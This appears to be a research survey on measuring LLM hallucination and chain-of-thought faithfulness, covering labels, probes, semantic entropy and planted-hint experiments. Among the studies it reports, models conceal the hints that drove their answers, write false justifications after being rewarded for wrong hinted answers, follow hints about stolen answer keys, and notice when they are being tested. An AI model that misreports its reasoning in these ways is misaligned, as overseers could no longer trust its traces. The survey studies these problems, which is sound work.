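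A model may hold information that it almost never puts into words, so tests that rely on its stated answers could all make the same mistake. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who married whom or who wrote a book. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They then added the reference answer to the list of candidates and used a probe to score every candidate from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

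Gekhman and colleagues pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and define the model's degree of knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The result depends on the scoring method. Across three models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with probes than with the best score based on the models' output probabilities, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

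This kind of knowledge is like that of someone who can pick the right name from a list but can't recall it. If recognition counts as knowing, even 1,000 failed attempts don't show that a model doesn't know the answer, and some of WACK's HK− labels are wrong. The labels are defensible if knowing an answer means being able to give it. More sampling can't settle which definition to use, but the choice affects what a detector should do with these answers.

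### Certain but wrong

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a successor to WACK, kept the six-answer test and also measured how certain the model was of its false answer. It replaced the snowballing prompts with ordinary requests for help, which human raters judged neutral. Llama still got 5.2% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong.

The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. The researchers set the cutoff for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, between 9% and 43% of the HK+ errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. These certain errors also recurred across prompt styles more often than chance would predict. For Llama on Natural Questions, the sets of certain errors under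 the probability measure overlapped by about 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Detectors that look for uncertainty tend to miss these errors, so they will score better on a test set that has few of them. Labels that only mark answers as "wrong" don't show how many of these errors a test set contains.

HACK also tried to check whether the split between HK+ and HK− is real. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations separately over correct and false answers, then added the difference between the averages to its activations while it answered further questions. This technique, called steering, adds no new facts, so it should help only where the model already has the information. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of HK+ errors and 5–7% of HK− errors, depending on the model and prompt.

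The gap is good evidence that the two groups differ on average, but weaker evidence that they differ in knowledge, because the procedure selects HK+ questions that the model answers correctly under slightly different conditions. Anything that counteracts the altered prompt should therefore bring back some right answers. In the WACK study, adding another instruction to be factual corrected 17–27% of Llama's HK+ errors on TriviaQA and at most 2% of its HK− errors. Steering also can't confirm the label of a single answer, since it left about four-fifths of the HK+ errors uncorrected.

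### Arbitrary answers and circular labels

Another approach defines confabulation by how answers vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) apply the word to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices). For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes says KRAS G12D, given identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

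This definition and WACK's labels divide up false answers very differently, as the sotorasib question shows.

| The model's answers | WACK's label | Confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always G12D | HK− | No, because the error is consistent |
| A different wrong answer each time | HK− | Yes |
| Sometimes G12C, sometimes G12D | None, because the question drops out | Yes, when the answer is wrong |
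| Always G12C with one prompt, but G12D with another | HK+ | Yes, if the change of prompt counts as an irrelevant detail |

The study's own example of a confabulation thus falls into the group that WACK and HACK discard.

The study's detector is semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers per question. It groups answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers' total probability. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, such as G12C and G12D.

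To label the outputs, the researchers generated one more answer to each question at a very low temperature and had GPT-4 judge whether it meant the same as the reference answer. For a separate test on short biographies written by GPT-4, they checked 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Neither procedure tests whether an answer is arbitrary, so the labels include errors of every kind, even the consistent ones that the definition excludes.

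Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the best other method. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between label and definition. They call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, since it isn't suited to finding consistent errors. That is plausible, but measuring the true figure would require labels that show which answers are arbitrary. The obvious way to make those labels is to ask each question repeatedly and check whether the answers vary, which is also how the detector works.

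Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times. It gives the same right answer every time on 60 questions, the same wrong answer every time on 20, and varying wrong answers on the other 20. A detector that measures variation perfectly will score the varying errors above all the right answers, but it will score the consistent errors the same as the right answers. If the label is "wrong", the detector's AUROC is 0.75, the average of 1 for the varying errors and 0.5 for the consistent ones. If the label is "wrong and varying", the same detector's AUROC is 1, though it still misses every consistent error. The perfect score shows only that questions with varying answers in one batch of samples also have varying answers in the next.

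The circularity is only partial if the label also requires the answer to be wrong, because a model's correct answers may also vary in wording or content. It becomes complete if consistency alone determines the label. Some definitions come close to this. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to answers that are "arbitrary or mutually inconsistent". Whether ignorance makes answers vary is an empirical question, and researchers can't answer it with a test set in which variation was used to label answers as ignorant.

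WACK's labels would also favour a detector based on variation between sampled answers. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly six times out of six, so the answers to known questions are always consistent. To test such a detector fairly, researchers need evidence of ignorance that doesn't come from repeated sampling. For example, they could use questions about events the model could not have read about.

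### When outputs and probes disagree

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for the model's knowledge in its internal activations. They asked GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early, fairly small models, questions with two possible answers and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They also trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. The probe was right more often than the model's own output, by less than 1 percentage point for GPT-J on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) and by more than 20 percentage points on CREAK (true and false statements about people and things).

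Some earlier researchers took disagreements between a model's output and a probe as a sign that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues sorted these disagreements into three classes by the confidence of the output and the probe.

- In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
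- In heterogeneity, the output and the probe do well on different questions, so the probe may be confidently right where the output is merely unsure.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the models' outputs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers used one prompt format per experiment and think a better one probably exists, especially for CREAK. Some of the apparent deception may therefore come from the prompt not drawing out what the model could do.

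Comparing the model's outputs with the probe's is also uneven, because the probe learned from many labelled examples and the model had none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on SciQ, a set of science questions, but did slightly worse on BoolQ. A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use in answering. For both reasons, a probe's confidence in the correct answer is weak evidence that the model "knew" it in a way that helps explain why it gave a false one.

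The word "confabulation" has nearly opposite meanings in these two studies. For Liu, Casper and colleagues, a confabulating model strongly prefers one wrong answer, so repeated sampling would usually produce the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues would not call this consistent error a confabulation, and semantic entropy would tend to miss it. A detector's score on "confabulations" from one study is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect those from the other.

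### Answering a question and its reverse

Researchers can also check a model's reasoning, not just its answers, for consistency. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. If a model answers "No" to both and writes a plausible argument each time, the two arguments can't both follow from one consistent way of comparing X and Y.

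Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such a pair of answers about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "No". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered "No". It answered "No" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

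An inconsistent pair is only evidence of bad reasoning if the questions really have opposite answers. The researchers compared lesser-known places, people and works, and kept only those for which they found values in at least two sources. They required a minimum difference between the values, and had GPT-4o remove questions with more than one reading or without an opposite. This left 4,834 pairs. Each model answered every question ten times, and a pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

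- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, leaned toward "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The conditions about leaning are meant to exclude pairs on which a model was merely erratic. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest rate was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

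The low rates are hard to interpret because some of the question pairs are ambiguous. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter, without seeing the filter's labels, and judged 2.0% to be ambiguous. For nine of the sixteen models, the share of unfaithful pairs was lower than that, so ambiguity could in principle account for all of them. At least one flagged pair was ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a large reasoning budget, said that Mérida and Pavlohrad were each smaller in area than the other, but sources give Mérida's area as either 27 or 59 square kilometres. Ambiguity can't plausibly explain the rate for GPT-4o mini, which was still 9.1% on a new set of geographical pairs chosen to leave less room for interpretation.

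Some pairs were also flagged only because of which answers the models happened to give. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

### What does an inconsistent pair prove about either trace?

Arcuschin and colleagues think that models often lean toward an answer because of how the question is worded, and then write reasons for it. They call this "implicit post-hoc rationalization". They also mention that a change of wording might instead alter which facts the model recalls. In that case, each trace could accurately describe how the model reasoned from the facts it recalled.

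The paper's clearest example involves two Indian films. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said in all 25 attempts that *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and said the reverse in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 but changed *Puratchikkaaran*'s date to suit the question. When asked for that date directly, it said it didn't know or, with extended reasoning, gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2008.

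The model clearly lacked the date, so the dates in its traces are confabulated. It is less certain that the traces also misrepresent the reasoning. If the model had invented a date without regard to the question's wording, the spread of dates would have been the same for both versions, and the two shares of "Yes" answers could not have added up to more than 100%. They added up to 192%, so the wording must have influenced the date. But the model may not have chosen "Yes" first. The wording could have suggested a date, and the model could then have compared the dates exactly as its trace describes.

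Other evidence favours rationalization in some cases. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs kept the same facts and changed only the style of argument, as with the river and the salt flat. Differences in what the model recalled can't explain these pairs. In about half of the pairs, however, only the facts changed. The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations before it began to reason. On types of question left out of its training, the best probe explained about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model said "Yes". This suggests that the leaning exists before the trace, but the result concerns whole types of question and doesn't show that the leaning decided any particular answer.

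Lack of knowledge seems to contribute to many of these pairs. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget included a question that the version with a small budget had failed at least once to answer definitely. Allowing models to answer "N/A" cut the rate of unfaithful pairs from 7.4% to 4.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but barely changed it for GPT-4o mini and slightly raised it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reports that unfaithful reasoning is more common on questions where a model's initial beliefs are weak. A set of inconsistent pairs may therefore contain many examples of missing knowledge as well as misreported reasoning, and a detector could score well on it by recognising obscure questions.

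Arcuschin and colleagues apply the label "unfaithful" to a pair of questions, but most detectors score one trace at a time. To test such a detector, a researcher has to decide which of the pair's twenty traces to label confabulated. Labeling only the traces with wrong answers would be grading by correctness again. Labeling all twenty would include the trace that compares hemispheres, which is sound and may be how the model reached its answer. Traces from consistent pairs aren't reliable examples of genuine reasoning either, because a model can give invented reasons for a right answer.

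## What does an experiment with planted hints establish about a reasoning trace?

When a model contradicts itself on a question and its reverse, researchers can tell that something besides the stated reasons influenced it, but they have to guess what. In an experiment with planted hints, they supply the influence themselves. They ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in the second trace.

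*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes a model that was asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without the hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam, the model switched to the Hohokam. In one trace, it wrote that the Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. Only the other trace looks like a confabulation, because it left out the professor and wrote that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and known for growing maize and squash.

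Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic with people. One advantage of testing models is that researchers can ask the same model the same question twice without it remembering the first time.

### Early results and reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the hints Turpin's team used included answers attributed to an authority and patterns in the position of the right answers. The hints systematically influenced the models, but the traces never mentioned them.

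Newer "reasoning models" learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). Young adds that the traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detector might find some of them just by counting words.

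Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with ordinary models on seven kinds of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 59% of the answers that switched, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. For another hint, the prompt gave solved examples with a black square beside the right option, then a new question with a square beside one option. R1 acknowledged the square 25% of the time. When the hint was a user's follow-up question, "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. Chua and Evans speculate that models treat some influences as more acceptable to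 mention than others.

DeepSeek-R1 has at least three published rates for acknowledging hints: 39% from Chen and colleagues, 59% when the hint was a professor's opinion, and 74.8% from Young. Young suggests that the 74.8% rate is higher than Chen and colleagues' because the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the standard for what counts as acknowledging was looser. Each rate depends on the hints and the judge used, so these rates are poor estimates of how often R1 confabulates in general.

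### How often do hints change answers?

A reasoning trace is a candidate for the label "confabulated" only when the hint changes the model's answer. Young measured how often this happens in 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. Averaged over the six hints, the share of answers that changed to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 41.2%.

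The kind of hint mattered even more. The percentages below divide Young's counts by the 5,976 runs with each hint.

| Hint | How it points to an answer | Answers that moved | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | Someone got the answer from the key through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 54% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 47% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor in the subject believes this answer | 2,034 | 34% |
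| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this answer as the key | 1,531 | 26% |
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 11% |
| Visual pattern | This answer comes first in the list of options | 186 | 3% |

Young's text ranks the professor's opinion above the grader hint, but the order is reversed in the counts. The percentages also slightly understate the hints' influence, because an answer can't move to an option the model had already chosen. The models answered 68–91% of the questions correctly without hints. If their errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, their answer without the hint already matched the hinted option in about 3–11% of runs.

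In a test set built from all these moves, the model would have written most of the traces after seeing a stolen answer key or learning which answer the grader would accept. A detector could score well on that set and still miss cases where a model defers to a professor.

### Motivated, aligned and resistant answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) label every answer a model gives to a hinted prompt, including answers the hint didn't change. They gave three small open models questions from four multiple-choice sets and wrote a hinted prompt for each option, so one prompt always pointed to the answer the model had already given without a hint. They then compared the model's answers with and without the hint.

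- The answer is motivated if the model chose a different option when asked plainly and switches to the hinted one.
- It is aligned if the model chooses the hinted option with or without the hint.
- It is resistant if the model chose a different option when asked plainly and keeps it despite the hint.

Occasionally a model switches to some third option, which fits none of the labels.

Resistant answers are easy to recognise because they differ from the hint. Motivated and aligned answers both match it, and their traces can be identical. Suppose two models are given the same prompt, which includes a professor's opinion that the Hohokam built the temple mounds, and both write the same trace about the Hohokam and their maize. Without the professor's opinion, the first model would have answered Mississippian, so its trace is motivated. The second would have wrongly answered Hohokam anyway, so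 its trace is aligned. The label depends on the model's answer in a separate run without the hint, and the hinted trace may contain no sign of that answer.

A trace labeled "aligned" isn't necessarily genuine. If a model could have calculated a triangle's perimeter but copied it from a hint, its trace is confabulated and still gets the "aligned" label. The label shows only that the model didn't need the hint.

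Mirtaheri and Belkin's own measurements are a reason for caution, because they show that information about the hint remains in the model whether or not the hint decides the answer. They trained probes to recover the hinted option from a model's activations at the end of traces that didn't mention the hint. For two of the three models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, the probes were right more than 86% of the time in every setting, and accuracy stayed high even when the final answer didn't follow the hint.

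The wording of a hint can also affect how a motivated answer should be interpreted. Mirtaheri and Belkin's most effective hint was a "consistency" hint, but Young's hint of the same name was the second weakest of six. Young's prompt refers to an earlier conversation, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin insert the hinted answer as if the model had just given it, then ask the model to explain its reasoning. That is close to asking for a justification, so the model may simply be following the prompt in some of the resulting traces.

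### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without hints and never chooses the option that a hint will later point to. On a second run without hints, 6 of its answers change to that option. With hints, 30 do. All 30 would be labeled "motivated", but about a fifth of them (6 out of 30) may be due to chance.

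*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes this correction by subtracting the rate of hinted answers without the hint from the rate with the hint, then dividing by the rate with the hint. In the example, (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.30 = 0.8, so the hint was decisive for at least 80% of the 30 answers, or 24. The number could be as high as 30, because the 6 questions that moved on the second plain run may not be among the 30 that moved with the hint. The calculation can't identify which answers depended on the hint, so the paper treats positive labels for single responses as unavailable and scores its monitors against the overall share instead.

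In Chua and Evans's models, randomness and small changes in the prompt switched about 1–5% of answers, while most hints switched about 10–30%. Chance could therefore account for between about 3% (1 out of 30) and half (5 out of 10) of the switches. The share would be smaller if some of the random switches went to options other than the hinted one. Young's visual-pattern hint switched 3% of answers (186), which is within Chua and Evans's range for chance. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but many of those 186 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

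Researchers can estimate chance moves without running the plain questions again by counting moves to options that are neither the plain answer nor the hinted one. A question with four options has two of these. If 12 of the 100 answers move to one of those two, and random moves are equally likely to land on any option, then about 6 of the moves to the hinted option are probably random too. Mirtaheri and Belkin found few moves to third options, which suggests that chance affected few of their labels. But this estimate fails if the model gives most of its probability to two options, because its random moves will then mostly be between those two.

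When a model's answer to a question varies between runs, one run with the hint and one without establish little about the hint's effect. Suppose the model picks the hinted option half the time, whether or not the prompt includes the hint. The pair of runs will then produce the label "motivated" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and "aligned" another quarter of the time, even though the hint has no effect.

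Chua and Evans, Mirtaheri and Belkin, and Young all reduced sampling randomness by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model picks the most probable token at each step. The model can still be sensitive to wording at this setting. On a close question, almost any added sentence might change the answer, and a second run without the hint wouldn't reveal this because it would mostly repeat the first. A better control would be the same prompt with the hint replaced by a sentence about a professor who names no option.

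Young's single plain run per question creates a further risk. If a model usually chooses the hinted wrong option but happened to choose another on its plain run, all six of its hinted answers could count as moves and receive false labels.

### Asking the same question many times

Sampling repeatedly with and without the hint gives two rates instead of two answers. Suppose a hint raises the rate of the hinted answer to one question from 10% to 70%. By the same formula, at least about 86% of the hinted answers given with the hint depended on it. If the rate for another question rises only from 60% to 70%, the minimum is about 14%. A single pair of runs could give both questions the same label, but a researcher who knows the rates can keep the first question and discard the second.

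Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Thought Branches* with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model answered each MMLU question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint, which was a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers choosing that option by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

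Even 100 runs leave some noise. If the model chooses an option half the time and the hint has no effect, the share of runs choosing that option will still appear to rise by 10 points on about 8% of such questions. The risk is close to zero for options that the model chooses only 5% of the time. Running the selected questions again would expose most of the false cases. The main drawback is the computation required, since replacing each of Young's runs with 100 would have meant generating more than 4 million answers.

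Macar and colleagues then examined how the hint had affected the 40 traces. They placed the first sentence of each trace in a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they included more of the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often signals second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

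The steps led a model that had never seen the hint toward the hinted answer, so these results fit poorly with the idea that a model given the hint settles on the answer and then writes steps that have no effect. Macar and colleagues describe the process as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Such a trace omits a cause of the answer but contains steps that contributed to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes that the omission alone makes the trace unfaithful.

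### Which answer should the hint point to?

Researchers can hint at a wrong answer, the right one, or each option in turn. The choice affects how reliable the labels are and can let a detector score well without detecting confabulation.

*CRoS* (2026), which trains models to write more faithful traces, adds hints that point to wrong answers to open-ended questions the model gets right without a hint. On a four-option question, a model that abandons its correct answer and picks another at random has a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted option. A chance match is much less likely on an open-ended question, so a switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint had an effect.

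But this design has no aligned answers, because the hint never matches the plain answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that if hints are wrong and the model rarely makes the same mistake without them, nearly every answer that matches a hint is motivated. A detector can then compare the answer with the hint and ignore the trace. The paper therefore uses hints that point to the right answer, which the model often reaches by itself.

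Motivated and aligned answers are then both correct, but the motivated ones come from questions that the model got wrong without help, and the aligned ones from questions that it got right. A detector could separate many of them by recognising hard questions.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's method of hinting at every option leaves detectors a different shortcut, which is to check whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint and is equally likely to follow any hint. Its aligned answers are the same as its plain ones, so 30% of them are wrong. A motivated answer is always wrong if the plain answer was right. If the plain answer was wrong, the motivated answer is wrong two-thirds of the time, because one of the other three options is right. Overall, 90% of the motivated answers are wrong. A detector that recognised only wrong answers would have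 an AUROC of 0.80 for separating motivated from aligned answers.

All of these designs allow shortcuts. Researchers could match motivated and aligned answers on correctness and difficulty before testing a detector, in addition to comparing the detector with simple baselines.

### Probes against a judge model

Mirtaheri and Belkin used their labels to compare two kinds of detector. One was a probe that classifies activations by their similarity to labelled examples. During training, it repeatedly adjusts which directions in the activations count most toward similarity. For MMLU, they trained it on 3,200 questions, each hinted toward every option, and tested it on 800 others. The other detector was a judge model, GPT-5 nano, which read the hinted prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the hint. It then estimated the probability that the model that wrote the trace would have answered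 differently without the hint.

The researchers left out traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", except with the consistency hint. A probe applied before the model had written anything separated motivated from aligned answers about as well as the judge did with the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace beat the judge for all three models, though by less for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two. The researchers also used early probes to separate motivated answers from all the others, including resistant ones, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82 depending on the model, question set and hint.

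The comparison favours the probe in some ways. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the judge, GPT-5 nano, is a small model that received only instructions. The filter also removed the traces with the most obvious evidence. The results show that activations contain information about the label that this judge didn't get from the text, but a stronger judge might get more.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open which features the probes use and whether those features help cause the switch. They suggest that a model may commit to the hinted answer early and then write a defence of it. But a model that is unsure of the answer may also be easier to sway, and a probe could predict many switches by detecting that uncertainty. The results fit this explanation, since the models resisted hints most on algebra problems and followed them most on commonsense questions, where the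 right option is often less clear. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not test a classifier that sees only the question and the hint, as Kazei did for ConfabQA.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the results of their probes for recovering the hint. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an expert's opinion as the hint, a probe in a middle layer identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace and 95% near the end, but its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing in between. The model may return to the hint as it approaches its answer. That would be compatible with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and measured different things.

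### Planted hints and ordinary confabulation

Some planted hints closely resemble ordinary use, in which people tell chatbots what they think the answer is, ask them to defend earlier replies, and paste in documents that contain a solution. When a model in an experiment adopts a user's opinion and presents it as its own conclusion, the experiment reproduces a problem from ordinary use fairly directly.

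A model can reasonably follow a hint, but it is at fault if it then gives other reasons for its answer. A Stanford professor's opinion, for example, is evidence, and a person who was unsure about the temple-mound builders might sensibly defer to it.

Many confabulations have no comparable hint. A model may invent the release date of a film because it never learned the real one, or lean toward "No" because of how a question is worded. Researchers can't remove these influences by deleting a sentence from the prompt. Chua and Evans acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and that they tested only whether models describe one influence. A trace can correctly describe the professor's influence and still be wrong about everything else that led to the answer. For the same reason, researchers can't assume that resistant traces are genuine. Mirtaheri and Belkin say their results still need testing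 beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, a problem discussed in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They may therefore treat a planted hint differently from the same words in ordinary use. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models voiced a suspicion of being tested in 57–84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 5–24% of the real sessions analysed from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

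Researchers can make the hint less conspicuous by varying a detail that would be in the prompt anyway. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, and changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Earlier work had found that such names can change a model's decisions, although the traces almost never mention race or gender. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés and grouped similar sentences to see which ones pushed the model toward "yes" or "no". Sentences about the applicant being overqualified, for example, pushed it strongly toward "no".

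In the study, the applicant's name changed how often the model used some of these arguments, which helps explain the differences in its decisions. But a model may call an applicant overqualified regardless of their name, so a single rejection on those grounds may or may not be biased.

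## Is a trace confabulated if it leaves out the hint?

When a hint changes a model's answer, researchers usually look for the hint in the trace and label the trace unfaithful if they don't find it. But a mention of the hint is only one possible standard for an honest trace. There are at least four:

1. The trace mentions the hint.
2. The trace says that the answer depended on the hint.
3. The steps in the trace carry the hint's influence, meaning that they helped lead the model to the hinted answer.
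4. The trace makes no false claim about where the answer came from.

Each standard is harder to check than the one before. A keyword search can find a mention, and a careful reader can often tell whether a trace credits the hint. Testing whether the steps carried the hint's influence takes further experiments on the model. A labeler can't recognise a false claim about an answer's source without knowing the real source. A trace can also meet a harder standard while failing an easier one.

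Suppose a professor's opinion made a model name the Hohokam as the temple-mound builders. The model might have written any of these four traces.

| Trace | Mentions the hint | Credits the hint | Steps carry the influence | No false claim about the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor favours the Hohokam, so I'll defer. | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The professor favours the Hohokam, and my own analysis independently agrees. | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
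| The Hohokam grew maize and squash, so they fit best. | No | No | Unknown | Disputed |
| I know from my training that the Hohokam built the mounds. | No | No | Unknown | No |

A search for the word "professor" would pass the trace that falsely claims an independent analysis and fail the trace about maize and squash, even though the model may really have used that argument.

### Three classifiers, one set of traces

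Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, measured how much the choice of standard matters. The data were 10,276 traces from the same 12 models and five of the same six hints as in Young's earlier study, leaving out the visual pattern. In every case the model had moved to the hinted answer. Three classifiers labeled all the traces:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, found 74.4% of the traces faithful.
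- A combined classifier ran the same search, then had three judge models vote on the traces that the search had not caught. It found 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which was meant to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful.

Young's figures for the keyword search are inconsistent. The rates for the five hints, weighted by the number of traces, average 81.9%, but Young gives the overall rate as 74.4%. The figures for the other two classifiers are consistent, so the comparison by hint below uses only those.

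| Hint | Traces | Faithful, combined classifier | Faithful, Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, both classifiers labeled 1,095 traces faithful and 54 unfaithful, so they agreed on 56.5% of the traces. Only the combined classifier labeled another 883 faithful, and only Sonnet labeled another 2 faithful. In total, the combined classifier labeled about 97.2% faithful and Sonnet about 53.9%. They would have agreed by chance on 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461, or about 53.7%, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

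Sonnet gave the label "faithful" to almost none of the traces that the combined classifier failed, which suggests that their labels are related even though kappa is close to zero. Given how often each classifier used the label "faithful", kappa could not have been higher than about 0.064. The classifiers seem to disagree mostly about how much acknowledgment of the hint to require, and much less about what the traces contain.

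Young's examples support this reading. In one common pattern, a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword search passes this trace because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet fails it because it presents the analysis, rather than the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. Young calls these two standards "mention" and "dependence", and considers both defensible.

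The definition doesn't explain every disagreement. If one classifier were just stricter than the other, they would disagree in only one direction, but for the grader hint they disagree in both. Their overall rates differ by less than 3 percentage points, but their labels differ on 543 traces, or 19%. The combined classifier alone passed 313 of these, and Sonnet alone passed the other 230. Some disagreements are probably ordinary mistakes or hard cases. For example, when a model wrote that an answer fit the "expected format", Sonnet counted this as a reference to the metadata hint, and the keyword search did not. The three voting judges were also given at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so they may have missed some mentions.

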